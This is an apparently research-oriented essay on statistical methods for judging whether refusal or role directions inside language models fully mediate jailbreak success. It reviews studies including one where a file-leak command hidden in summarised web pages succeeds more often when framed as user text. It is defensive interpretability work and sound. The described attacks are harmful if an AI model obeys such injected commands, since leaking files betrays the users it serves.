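Changing the style could also affect the response in ways that don't involve the role reading. The original style may resemble training examples in which a decision to help led straight to an answer. The rewritten passage may look more like a familiar jailbreak, or lead the model to treat the request as more harmful. In each case, the change in style would lower both the role reading and the success rate. The result with absurd arguments makes it unlikely that the argument itself persuades the model, but it doesn't rule out these other explanations.

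In a second, better-designed experiment, Ye and colleagues hid the same command to leak a file in web pages that a model was summarising. They surrounded the command with 212 different templates, some of which attributed it to the user, and measured the reading only on the command, whose wording stayed the same. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the command registered more strongly as user text. Success still rose with the reading among templates that all attributed the command to the user, so the pattern doesn't just reflect a difference between templates with and without that attribution. However, the surrounding words still varied and could have influenced the model directly.

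In both experiments, Ye and colleagues changed the text and measured the probe's reading. They did not set the reading directly, so neither experiment shows what share of the jailbreak's effect the representation mediates. A restoration test would run the original forged passage with its position along the probe's direction set to the value from the rewritten passage, and measure how far the success rate fell from 61% towards 10%. Because the two passages contain different words, an experimenter would have to match their average positions instead of copying values token by token. The direction that best detects a role label may not be the one the model uses, so a failed test would count against the probe's direction but not against role confusion in general.

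## What would show that mediation is complete rather than partial?

Suppose someone ran the missing restoration test on a persona or role direction and found that restoring the direction undid 92% of a jailbreak's effect. Mediation could be complete and the other 8% noise, or the 8% could come from a small second route. Psychologists have argued for decades about how to tell these apart, and the result of the rule they used most often depends on the number of participants in the experiment.

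### Where the labels come from

The rule comes from a procedure that the psychologists Baron and Kenny described in 1986. A researcher first checks that a cause has a statistically significant effect on an outcome, meaning one so large that chance alone would rarely produce it. The researcher then adds the proposed mediator to the statistical model. The part of the effect that the mediator doesn't account for is the direct effect. Researchers call the mediation "full" or "complete" if the direct effect is not significant, and "partial" if it is.

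Rucker, Preacher and colleagues (2011), in *Mediation Analysis in Social Psychology*, found that more than a third of the articles testing mediation in two leading journals labeled it "full" or "partial". They object that a direct effect can fail to reach significance because the sample is small. In their simulations, which held the underlying effects constant, the proportion of mediation results that counted as "full" fell as the sample size grew.

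In one of their examples, people listed either two or ten positive thoughts about an issue. Listing ten is harder, and it left people's attitudes 1.18 points less favourable. People's confidence in their own thoughts accounted for 0.71 points of this effect. The remaining 0.47 was not statistically significant, so by the usual rule confidence fully mediated the effect, although it accounted for only 60% of it. The experimenters then tested a second mediator, unprompted negative thoughts, which accounted for a significant part of the effect even after they controlled for confidence.

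The same thing can happen with a jailbreak. In this invented example, the rates are identical in both columns and only the number of requests differs:

| | 100 requests | 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Non-refusals, plain request | 5 | 50 |
| Non-refusals, jailbroken prompt | 90 | 900 |
| Non-refusals, restoration test | 12 | 120 |
| Share by the restoration test | 92% | 92% |
| Remaining effect (restoration − plain) | 7 points | 7 points |
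| 95% interval for the remaining effect | −1 to 15 | 5 to 9 |
| Label by the significance rule | complete | partial |

The intervals treat the runs as independent samples. Because all the runs use the same requests, a paired calculation would usually give narrower intervals, but the problem would be the same. Under this rule, testing fewer requests makes it easier for a researcher to claim complete mediation.

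### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical statisticians faced a similar question when they wanted shorter trials. A drug to prevent heart disease may take years to show a benefit, but its effect on cholesterol appears much sooner. A trial can measure cholesterol in place of heart disease, as a "surrogate endpoint", only if the drug's effect on the disease comes through its effect on cholesterol.

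Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict criterion for a surrogate, a measure that stands in for the true outcome. The surrogate must predict the true outcome, and among patients with the same history on the surrogate, the rate of that outcome must not depend on which treatment they received. For tumour shrinkage to stand in for survival, for example, the treatments can't differ in their effect on survival through any pathway that bypasses the tumour, such as life-threatening side effects.

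If mediation is complete, the refusal rate should depend on the mediator's value and not on which prompt the rest of the model is processing. The restoration test should then give the same refusal rate as the plain request, and the transfer test should give the same rate as the jailbroken prompt. The restoration test alone can't show that mediation is complete, because it also undoes the whole effect when the mediator works only in combination with something else in the prompt.

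Prentice also made the criterion depend on the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a refusal direction could mediate the whole effect of an optimised suffix but only part of the effect of a roleplay prompt.

The criterion is hard to verify, as Molenberghs et al. (2002) note. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, pointed out that a non-significant remaining effect is not necessarily strong evidence for a surrogate. They suggested also estimating the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains:

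proportion explained = 1 − (effect after adjusting for the surrogate / effect before adjusting)

They would then require the lower end of the 95% interval for this proportion to exceed a chosen value, such as 50% or 75%.

Freedman and colleagues tried this on a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug in 3,806 men. On the log-odds scale, the drug's effect on heart disease was −0.261 before adjusting for cholesterol and −0.131 afterwards. Cholesterol therefore explained 50% of the effect, and the remaining effect was not significant. By Baron and Kenny's rule, this would be complete mediation. But the 95% interval for the proportion explained ran from 7% to 591%, which they considered too wide to be useful.

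The total effect in that trial was only about twice its standard error. Freedman and colleagues calculated what a trial could show if its total effect were four times the standard error and the surrogate explained the whole effect. With estimates as closely correlated as those in the cholesterol trial, such a trial would have a 92% chance of showing that the surrogate explained at least half of the effect, but only a 25% chance of showing that it explained at least three quarters.

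A strong jailbreak makes the task much easier. In the invented example with 100 requests, the total effect of 85 points is about 23 times its standard error. The experimenter can also set the mediator directly, whereas Freedman and colleagues had to adjust for the men's observed cholesterol levels. It is therefore reasonable to require a share much higher than half before calling a jailbreak's mediation complete.

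### A margin fixed in advance

An equivalence test requires evidence that any effect not passing through the mediator is negligible, instead of assuming so when no such effect is detected. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest remaining effect that would be too small to matter. Mediation counts as complete only if the whole confidence interval for the remaining effect lies within the margin. If the whole interval lies beyond the margin, mediation is partial, provided the mediator carries some of the effect. If the interval crosses the margin, the experiment hasn't settled the question.

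With a margin of 10 points, the invented experiment with 100 requests is inconclusive because its interval extends to 15. The one with 1,000 requests meets the margin in the restoration test because its interval stops at 9. Its remaining effect is significantly different from zero but small enough to ignore by the experimenter's standard. When a margin is used, testing more requests makes it easier to establish complete mediation if it is true. The transfer test needs the same check, using the difference between the jailbroken run and the transfer run.

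The experimenter has to set the margin for a negligible remainder before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone who sees an interval ending at 9 points could choose a margin of 10 to fit it. It also makes sense to set the margin as a share of the total effect, because 10 points are 12% of an 85-point effect but two thirds of a 15-point one. The right size also depends on the purpose. A remainder of 5 points may be negligible in an explanation of how an attack works, but a developer who relied on the same mediator to block 100,000 attempts would let through about 5,000 that the model would have refused as plain requests.

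A small remaining effect can also be the sum of two larger effects that cancel. Rucker and colleagues describe a case in which intelligence improves performance on a task by increasing ability, but also harms it by making the task boring. A roleplay might weaken refusal by 20 points through one route that bypasses the mediator and strengthen it by 20 through another. Restoring the mediator would then leave no effect, even though both routes were active. Equivalence shows that the effects of the other routes add up to almost nothing, and only further interventions on those routes can show whether they exist.

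Rucker and colleagues argue that nobody can prove full mediation, because that would require measuring every possible mediator without error. Interpretability researchers can read a model's states almost exactly, but the refusal direction they estimate may only approximate the quantity the model uses, which has a similar effect to measurement error. If restoring the direction removes only part of the jailbreak's effect, the jailbreak could also be working through a second route, or the direction could be poorly estimated.

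### When refusal returns every time

Suppose restoration brings back refusal on all 100 held-out prompts. It is tempting to conclude that nothing bypasses the mediator, but a failure rate above zero could easily produce no failures in 100 attempts. If p is the true failure rate, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

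(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 2.95%

The result is therefore compatible with refusal failing to return on up to about 3% of prompts. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 prompts without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000. A single failure in 100 prompts would raise the bound to 4.7%.

This calculation assumes the prompts are drawn independently from the population the claim covers. A hundred prompts that combine ten requests with ten versions of one roleplay provide less information than a hundred unrelated prompts. The calculation also covers only one reply to each prompt. If the model samples its replies, it may refuse a prompt once but not every time.

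A perfect score may come from something other than the proposed representation. In Kwon's study, even an average benign state restored refusal completely in one model, and a direction that makes the model refuse everything would also score 100 out of 100. The experimenter therefore needs to test control directions and apply the same intervention to benign requests, which the model should still answer.

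### The same average from different prompts

An average share can also hide differences between prompts. Suppose a model refuses 100 plain requests every time, and a jailbreak raises the chance of a non-refusal to 90% on each of them. Two possible mediators give these non-refusal rates in the restoration test:

| | Requests 1–50 | Requests 51–100 | Average | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator A | 45% | 45% | 45% | 50% |
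| Mediator B | 0% | 90% | 45% | 50% |

If mediator A carries half of the effect on each of 100 requests, and mediator B carries all of it on the first 50 and none on the rest, an experimenter who collects one reply per request can't tell them apart, because both produce about 45 non-refusals. With 20 replies per request, mediator A produces about 9 non-refusals on each request, while mediator B produces none on half of the requests and about 18 on each of the others. If the model always chooses its most probable next token, repeated runs give the same reply, so the experimenter needs a finer measure, such as the log-odds that the reply opens with a refusal.

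With mediator A, the next step is to look for a second route that operates on every request. With mediator B, it is to find out what distinguishes the two groups of requests, perhaps the category of harm or the wording. An experimenter can't select the 50 requests on which restoration worked and report complete mediation for those, because choosing them that way guarantees the result. To support the claim, the experimenter would need a rule that sorts new requests into the two groups before running the restoration test.

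A high average can include requests on which mediation fails completely. If restoring the representation undoes the jailbreak's whole effect on 95 requests and none of it on another 5, the average share undone is 95%, but an attacker who found those 5 could still use the jailbreak on them as successfully as before.

### Complete for refusal, partial for harmful compliance

A mediator can be complete for one outcome and partial for another in the same experiment. Here are invented results for 100 requests, with a judge that reads the content and counts a reply as a refusal only if it gives no harmful content:

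| Run | Refusal | Harmful compliance | Other replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Jailbroken prompt | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Restoration test | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Transfer test | 10 | 20 | 70 |

For refusal, both tests give a share of 90 / 90, or 100%. For harmful compliance, the restoration test gives 60 / 60, or 100%, but the transfer test gives only 20 / 60, or 33%. Changing the mediator on the plain request stops the model from refusing, but most of its replies are then vague or off topic. The other 40 harmful answers appear only when the rest of the jailbroken prompt is also present, perhaps because that text specifies a format and level of detail.

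A restoration test can't show this difference when refusal returns on every request, because a model that refuses gives no harmful content. Any claim that a representation fully explains harmful compliance therefore needs the transfer test. The outcomes can also differ in the restoration test if string matching counts some replies as refusals even though they apologise and then give the harmful content.

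Kwon's attention cut shows a gap in the opposite direction. When applied throughout the reply, it undid 27% of the forced opening's effect on refusal but removed 94% of the harmful content. Neither figure measures the share of the effect that is mediated, because cutting attention doesn't set a mediator to the value it would have under the plain request.

### Can more dimensions complete a partial mediator?

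When one direction carries only part of an effect, a natural response is to add a second and a third. Shih, Winnicki and Cao tried this in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (September 2026), on a problem unrelated to jailbreaks. They gave models a false claim, stated either confidently ("The grass is definitely purple") or as an unverified rumour, then asked what colour the grass was. Models followed the false claim more often when it sounded authoritative.

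Shih and colleagues computed a direction for authority as the difference between the mean states for high- and low-authority prompts whose statements were true. They then took matched pairs of prompts with false statements and swapped the states' positions along that direction, each way, at the last token in eight layers. These swaps correspond to a restoration test and a transfer test, and the paper's mediation index is the average of the shares from the two tests.

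Their headline figures for three models, 30% to 68%, are the sum of the two shares rather than their average, so complete mediation would be 200%. The averages are 15% to 34%.

For the test with more dimensions, Shih and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B. They kept the authority direction and added up to three more, which they extracted from the differences between matched prompts with false statements. They found all the directions using 36 subjects, such as grass, and tested them on 24 new ones:

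| Directions per layer | Average share of the total effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 4 | 84% |

Two directions accounted for 69% of the total effect, and four left 16% unexplained. The effect of two directions was 0.827 of the effect of four (95% interval 0.754 to 0.900). This ratio is relative to the effect of four directions, not the total effect.

The extra directions also failed their controls. Shih and colleagues shuffled the high- and low-authority labels 99 times and rebuilt the directions each time. All 99 shuffled sets did at least as well as the real set with two directions, and 66 did with four. They also kept the original authority direction and replaced the second with random mixtures from the same four-dimensional space, and the real second direction did not stand out from these. Shih and colleagues conclude that the added directions affect the model's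 choice on new subjects, but that the evidence doesn't tie them specifically to authority.

The shuffled control may be harder to beat than it seems. Before extracting the extra directions, Shih and colleagues subtracted the average difference between the high- and low-authority prompts. With shuffled labels, that average is close to zero, so subtracting it removes little, and the shuffled directions could still contain much of the real authority signal. If so, failing to beat this control would show that the correct labels weren't needed to find useful directions, but the directions might still represent authority.

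A rise in the share of a jailbreak's effect accounted for as researchers add directions is weak evidence that they have found the whole mediator. With each added direction, they copy more of the model's state from one prompt to the other, and copying along every direction is the same as copying the whole state. The share will therefore usually approach the result of copying the whole state at those tokens and layers, whatever the directions represent. An experimenter who adds directions to a refusal direction should compare each set with control sets of the same size and with the whole state. Without those comparisons, four directions that together undo a jailbreak could include anything that differs between the two prompts, and calling them one representation of refusal would be misleading.

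Averaging the two swaps can also hide a difference between them. In another experiment, Shih and colleagues inserted authority values from the colour prompts into prompts about what objects are made of. The probability of the false answer fell by 0.25 on high-authority prompts but rose by only 0.14 on low-authority ones, out of a total gap of 0.57. The swaps therefore accounted for about 44% and 25% of the gap, which average to 35%.

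### When an experiment supports no percentage

Sometimes a paper reports the numbers needed to calculate a percentage, but its experiment doesn't justify calculating one. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (July 2026), Kumar, Vold and colleagues studied why models tend to reassure people who ask for advice, even when a good adviser would challenge them. They trained an open model, Olmo-3-7B, to choose its approach more appropriately. Before training, it gave constructive pushback on about 16% of the posts that called for it. The most successful training method raised this to about 54%.

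Kumar and colleagues then looked for the direction along which training had shifted the model's replies on average. When they set the trained model's position along this direction to the original model's average, at every token and in nearly every layer, pushback fell from 54% to 39%. One could calculate a mediated share of (54 − 39) / (54 − 16), or 39%.

They decline to give any such percentage for three reasons. They had random-direction controls for only two of the six trained models, and this wasn't one of them, so part of the drop could be generic disruption. They also intervened in many layers at once, which makes it hard to attribute the drop to one representation at one place. Finally, they tested the direction partly on posts they had used to find it, which can make a direction look more effective than it would be on new posts.

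The choice of replacement value is also a problem. Kumar and colleagues used the original model's average value instead of its value for each post, and they note that the replacement removes one component per layer without undoing the training. The same objections apply to many jailbreak experiments that restore refusal with an average state or a chosen steering strength.

### Should researchers keep the labels?

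Rucker and colleagues would drop "full" and "partial" and report the size of each effect instead. A claim of full mediation discourages others from looking for further routes, as it might have done in the experiment on positive thoughts. "Partial" makes a finding sound less important, and it can mean anything from a trivial share to nearly all of the effect. Meule, in a commentary on mediation testing, adds that the idea of partial mediation is moot under the current understanding of the method. *On Partial Versus Full Mediation and the Importance of Effect Sizes* extends the critique and evaluates several measures of effect size.

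The case against labeling mediation "complete" or "partial" is at least as strong for jailbreaks. The four rates and their intervals are enough to judge completeness, and readers can apply margins that suit their purposes. A developer and an interpretability researcher could reasonably disagree about whether a 5-point remainder matters, and a label would hide that they were using different standards.

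But dropping the words won't stop researchers from making the claims. To write that an attack "works by suppressing the refusal direction" is to suggest complete mediation without using the term, and readers need to know what evidence would justify it. The estimates should therefore always come first, with "complete" reserved for results that meet a margin fixed in advance. These are the tests that each claim needs:

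| Claim about a representation | Tests required |
|---|---|
| It influences the outcome | Steering along it or removing it changes the outcome on held-out prompts more than matched control directions do. |
| It partly mediates the jailbreak's effect | The jailbreak changes it. Copying each request's own value in a restoration or transfer test changes the outcome more than controls do. In at least one of the two tests, the whole interval for the remaining effect lies beyond the margin. |
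| It completely mediates the effect in the tested setting | The jailbreak changes it, and it passes the same controls. In both tests, the whole interval for the remaining effect lies within a margin fixed in advance, for every outcome the claim covers. Results for individual prompts show no group that the mediator misses. Benign requests still get answers. The mediator is not a complete cut, where the result would be true by construction. |
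| It completely mediates the effect in general | It meets all the requirements for the tested setting across a sample of models, attacks and kinds of request that represents the whole range the claim covers. |

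## Can a few tested settings support a complete causal chain?

A claim about jailbreaks in general needs evidence from many combinations of model, attack, layer, token position and intervention strength, but most experiments cover only a few. Testing one attack on every layer of a 16-layer model, at seven token positions and four strengths, already produces 448 combinations, and researchers usually report only one or two of them in detail.

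### The best of twelve cells

Suppose an experimenter tests 12 independent cells at the 5% significance level, and the intervention has no effect in any of them. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

Adjacent layers hold similar states, so the cells in a real experiment are seldom independent, which usually lowers the chance of at least one false positive. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of cells, so that each is tested at 0.4%. This keeps the chance of at least one false positive at 5% or less, whether or not the cells are independent.

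Choosing the best cell also inflates the estimate when the effect is real. If restoring a direction brings back 10 points of refusal in all 12 cells, and each estimate has a standard error of 5 points, the highest estimate will average about 18 points. An experimenter who reports it will correctly conclude that the intervention works but overstate the effect by about 80%. Rerunning the chosen cell on new prompts removes the inflation.

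*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that depends on the choice of layers. The researchers tested 30 attack prompts on Llama 2 7B, and four succeeded. They paired each attack with a benign prompt and built a graph for each prompt of how features in the model's first six layers influence one another. They then compared the two graphs on four measures. Only path rerouting, or how much the strongest paths in the benign graph changed under the attack, correlated significantly with the attack's success (r = 0.461, p = 0.010).

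When Wagle and colleagues extended the graphs to 16 layers, using the same prompts, the correlation fell to 0.213 (p = 0.258). They attribute the drop to layers where their features approximate the model poorly. That may explain part of it, but the original six layers already included two of the poorly approximated ones.

They also found that a threshold of 0.8 on path rerouting perfectly separated four successes from seven failures among prompts that move from a harmless topic to a harmful one. But they chose both the subgroup and the threshold after seeing the results, and they say the pattern needs replication. They couldn't test it on a further 500 prompt pairs because the benign and attack prompts in each pair had so little in common that the measure was always zero.

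### Separate prompts for finding, choosing and testing

Experimenters can avoid much of this by using three separate sets of prompts. They use the first set to compute the direction as a difference of means. They choose the layer, token position and strength on the second set, because the direction partly reflects peculiarities of the prompts used to compute it. They then test the chosen combination on the third set, because it scored best on the second partly by luck. An experimenter who dislikes the test result, changes the layer and tests again is using the third set to choose settings too.

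A study can separate some of these steps but not others. For example, Kwon's held-out test used new requests but kept the layer and strength from an earlier search.

Splitting prompts at random isn't enough if many of them share a template. The same roleplay text then appears in all three sets, so the test shows only that the intervention works on new requests inside a familiar roleplay. Prompts with the same template also tend to succeed or fail together. If each template appears in m prompts, and results within a template have correlation ρ, the effective number of prompts is roughly

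number of prompts / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 20 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.3 within templates, 200 prompts are equivalent to about 30 independent ones (200 / 6.7). To test whether a mediator works for new roleplays, the experimenter has to keep whole templates out of the first two sets. Requests that appear in several templates have to be held out in the same way.

### New prompts, new models and new training runs

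New prompts show whether a result holds for more requests of the same kind, but even ten thousand of them test only one attack on one model. Testing other attacks shows whether the mediator is specific to suffixes, for instance, and testing other models shows whether it is specific to one developer's methods. However, two developers' models usually differ in data, architecture and safety training, so if the result holds in only one, it is hard to tell why.

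Researchers have paid much less attention to the training run. A model starts from random weights and sees its training data in a random order, so a second run on the same data produces a different model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They took 75 pretrained models, three from each of 25 data recipes, and gave two copies of each the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. This produced 150 models, each with a billion parameters.

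They sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and calculated how often it failed to refuse each one. They then correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 samples:

| What the two models share | Correlation | Best attack template stays best | Reliable jailbreak stays reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 67% | 75.0% |
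| Data only | 0.811 | 27% | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | not given | 58.7% |

A reliable jailbreak here is one that the model fails to refuse at least nine times in ten. Two copies of one pretraining run were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts. Two separate runs on the same data differed in their vulnerabilities almost as much as runs on different data. Even repeating a run from the same random seed, with the same starting weights and data order, gave a correlation of only 0.844. Small numerical differences in GPU computations apparently gave the model different weaknesses.

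The judge model missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, and an audit against human labels reduced this to 27.8%. Because copies of one run give similar responses, shared errors by the judge could have made them look more alike than they were. To check this, Chang and colleagues themselves labelled 1,200 responses from four models. With these labels, the correlation between copies of one run was still 0.156 higher than between separate runs (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). The difference was 0.203 when the judge labelled the same responses.

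Their experiments also show how a large set of prompts can make a result look more precise than it is. One comparison tested whether two runs that begin with the same random weights have more similar weaknesses. The difference in correlation was −0.001, with a 95% interval of −0.008 to 0.007 when they resampled prompts. But when they left out one pretrained model at a time, the standard error was 0.051. Using thousands of prompts gave a precise estimate for those particular models, but the answer for training runs in general remained uncertain.

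### How much of the difference one direction carries

In an appendix, Chang and colleagues looked for the refusal direction in twelve models from three of these runs. Removing each model's own direction raised the share of plain harmful requests it did not refuse from 22–30% to 80–98%, so the direction had a similar role in every run. But the best layer and token position varied, and the directions from different runs were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of −0.02, compared with 0.95 between copies of one run.

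Removing another run's refusal direction from a model had almost no effect. When Chang and colleagues first applied the rotation that aligns the two models' states to that direction, removing it had on average 90% of the effect of removing the model's own direction. A researcher can therefore expect a second run to have a refusal direction, but has to look for it again.

They then tested whether positions along this direction explain why two runs refuse different prompts. For each jailbreak prompt, they changed one model's position along its own refusal direction to match the other run's position on the same prompt. They expressed both positions relative to each model's own average and spread, because the two models use different scales. They measured the result with a quantity they call closure:

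closure = (correlation after the change − correlation before it) / (correlation between copies of one run − correlation before it)

In round numbers, the change raised the correlation between two separate runs from 0.82 to 0.90. Copies of one run had a correlation of 0.98, so the change closed 0.08 of the 0.16 gap, or 50%. Over 12 tests, the average closure was 49% (95% interval 47% to 52%), and individual tests ranged from 40% to 62%.

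Giving each prompt a different prompt's value made the two models much less alike, with a closure of −123%. The result therefore depends on matching each value to its own prompt, and a general disturbance of the same size doesn't explain it. Values from a copy of the other run worked as well as values from the other run itself.

Closure concerns the difference between two models on the same jailbroken prompts, whereas the mediated share of a jailbreak's effect concerns the difference between plain and jailbroken prompts in one model. If two models had the same position along the direction on every prompt, matching their positions would do nothing and closure would be zero, even if every jailbreak worked entirely by lowering that position. A direction could also explain differences between models even if the jailbreak doesn't affect the position along it.

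The choice of layer also matters. Chang and colleagues first mapped every layer and token position in the twelve models and found that the last token in the later layers best matched the differences in refusal. They then fixed layer 13 before confirming the match on 72 models trained on other data. This guards well against selection, but they measured closure on models from the three runs where they first found the pattern. Only three layers of computation remain at that point, and many influences on the reply may already have combined.

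The mediated share measured in one checkpoint (one saved version of a trained model) is therefore evidence about that training run, and it could change in another run even if the mechanism stayed the same. Suppose a direction carries 90% of the effect of persona prompts and 20% of the effect of suffixes. The average share is 76% in a run where 80% of the successful attacks are persona prompts and the rest are suffixes, but 41% in a run where only 30% are persona prompts. Nobody has measured how much the share varies between runs. Doing so in large models would be expensive, and outside researchers seldom get more than one run of a commercial model to test.

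### Failure in a few cells

A negative result from a single layer and position can be misleading. Chang and colleagues first used a position in layer 11, chosen by the usual selection procedure, which ignores the last fifth of the layers. The same experiment there gave an average closure of 3%, with a 95% interval of −2% to 7%. Someone who tested only that layer and position would have concluded that the refusal direction explained almost none of the difference.

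If an intervention works in 2 of 12 settings, an experimenter who tries three at random will miss both 55% of the time. A restoration test can also fail because the intervention was too weak or because a backup component took over.

Wagle and colleagues obtained a negative result from even fewer tests. For each of their four successful attacks, they zeroed the three features that the attack had activated most strongly compared with the benign prompt. Refusal did not return in any of them. They conclude that the attacks spread their effects over many features, and that others compensate when a few are missing.

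Because all four attempts failed, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the intervention's true success rate is 53%, so even an intervention that works on about half of such attacks could have failed all four times. Lowering the bound below 10% would take 29 failures in a row.

The explanation of many small effects also fits one of the four attacks poorly. That attack moved from gravity to collapsing buildings and activated only three new features by Wagle and colleagues' count, so the intervention should have removed all of them. The important features could have been in later layers, which the graphs didn't cover. The attack could also have weakened the important features, and setting other features to zero would not restore them. Wagle and colleagues acknowledge that strong activation doesn't mean strong influence, so the experiment may have removed the wrong features.

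### Why two links do not make a chain

A causal chain is a stronger claim than a single mediator. In a chain, the jailbreak changes one quantity, which changes another, which changes the reply. Ye and colleagues claim such a chain in their account of role confusion.

*Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, states that if X causes Y and Y causes Z, then X causes Z. For example, fire causes smoke and smoke sets off an alarm, so fire sets off the alarm. In a linear model, the effect of X on Z is the effect of X on Y multiplied by the effect of Y on Z. This reasoning works when the effects are the same in every case, but in a language model they can differ from prompt to prompt.

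In this invented example, a jailbreak lowers a refusal direction on half of 100 requests, and the model relies on that direction only for the other half:

| | Requests 1–50 | Requests 51–100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far the jailbreak lowers the direction | 2 units | 0 | 1 unit |
| Rise in non-refusal per unit lowered | 0 | 50 points | 25 points |
| Effect that passes through the direction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

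An experimenter who measured the links separately would find that the jailbreak lowers the direction by 1 unit on average, and that each unit of lowering raises non-refusal by 25 points on average. Multiplying these gives an effect of 25 points through the direction, but the true effect is zero on every request. The two figures differ because the average of the products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance of the two links, which is −25 here.

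*Defining and estimating causal direct and indirect effects* (2015) avoids this problem by defining the indirect effect within one patient. The restoration test does the same within one request, so both links must hold on that request. The test would correctly give zero in the example above.

Both links can also hold on the same request without forming a chain. If the mediator is a whole layer, for instance, a roleplay might change the part that represents the topic, while refusal depends on the part that represents harm. Both links would then hold, but the roleplay's change to the layer would not affect refusal. The same problem arises if a jailbreak changes a direction at the request's tokens but the model uses that direction only where the reply begins.

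Testing a chain of two mediators, call them the harm reading and the refusal control, requires runs that involve both. Here are some invented results:

| Run on the jailbroken prompt | Non-refusal rate |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 90% |
| Harm reading restored | 40% |
| Harm reading restored, refusal control held at its jailbroken value | 85% |
| Only the refusal control changed, to the value it took when the harm reading was restored | 45% |

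Restoring the harm reading lowers non-refusal by 50 points, but by only 5 if the refusal control is held fixed. Setting the refusal control to the value it would take if the harm reading were restored, and changing nothing else, lowers non-refusal by 45 points. These results would be good evidence that most of the effect of restoring the harm reading passes through the refusal control. If the two mediators worked separately, holding the refusal control fixed would make little difference to the 50-point drop.

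Small losses also compound along a chain. If each of three links passed on 90% of the effect it received, and these shares multiplied, the whole chain would carry 73% of the original effect. Each link could therefore meet its own equivalence margin while the chain left more than a quarter of the effect unexplained.

### The chain proposed for harmful generation

*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (Ganguli and Moraffah, 2026) proposes a chain in which early layers detect that a prompt is harmful, late feed-forward (MLP) blocks turn this into a signal to comply or refuse, and a small set of neurons in the final layer then acts as a gate on the reply.

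They studied pairs of prompts that differ by a few words, such as a request for a tutorial on making a bomb and one on making a book. None of the prompts is a jailbreak. They replaced parts of the model's activity on the harmful prompt with the corresponding activity on the harmless one, and measured how much closer the probabilities for the next token came to those for the harmless prompt:

indirect effect = distance before the replacement − distance after it

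A positive value doesn't show that the replaced part was generating harmful content. A safety-trained model should refuse the harmful prompt and answer the harmless one, so a replacement that brings the two closer could be removing the model's recognition of harm or changing the topic from bombs to books. Four of the six models were base models, so it is even less clear that the difference concerned refusal.

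The tests cover some of the proposed links and leave out others:

| Proposed link | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers to late feed-forward blocks | none | |
| Late feed-forward blocks to the reply | one block replaced at a time, six models | positive, from about 0.01 in Llama 3.2 3B to 0.25 in Qwen2.5-3B |
| Late feed-forward blocks to final-layer neurons | none | |
| Final-layer neurons to the reply | one small group of neurons replaced at a time | negative |

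Ganguli and Moraffah tested each stage's effect on the next token separately. They didn't change one stage and measure the effect on the following stage, or hold a later stage fixed while changing an earlier one. Their evidence that the early layers supply the signal is that replacing the first attention block moved the output further from the harmless prompt's output. This suggests that the block matters, but it doesn't show which later stages the block affects.

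The results for whole layers are hard to reconcile with the method as described. Ganguli and Moraffah describe replacing the states of all tokens at a layer. All later computation depends on those states, so the next-token probabilities should match the harmless prompt's exactly, whichever layer they chose. Instead, they report effects near zero in the middle layers and below zero in the last. They may have replaced only part of the state, or the tokens of the two prompts may not have lined up.

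The claim that a few neurons act as a gate has the weakest support. Effects at this level were around one ten-thousandth, and in most models the late layers had no statistically significant peak. Ganguli and Moraffah take the lack of significant effects from individual neurons as confirmation that a sparse set is responsible. But if a few neurons controlled the reply, replacing the groups that contained them should have had a large effect. Small effects everywhere fit better with a function that is spread over many neurons or has backups. The negative values in the final layer could mean that the copied activity didn't fit the rest of the computation, which would disrupt the output even if there were no gate.

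The evidence that a late signal acts as a final gate comes mainly from a case study of one prompt pair in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Replacing layer 22 had an effect of 0.26, and replacing layer 27, the last layer, had an effect of −0.08. At layer 22, the most probable next token changed from "calor" to "shelter". Ganguli and Moraffah interpret such changes as the model bypassing its safety guardrails, but neither word is an obvious start to a refusal or a harmful answer.

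It is also unclear which models the general pattern covers, because the 1-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 is listed in the text but the 3-billion-parameter version appears in the caption to the layer results. A direct test of the chain would use one safety-trained model and the same prompts throughout. It would restore the early layers' contribution under a jailbreak, check whether the late feed-forward blocks and then the final neurons changed as predicted, and hold each later stage fixed in turn to see how much refusal still returned.
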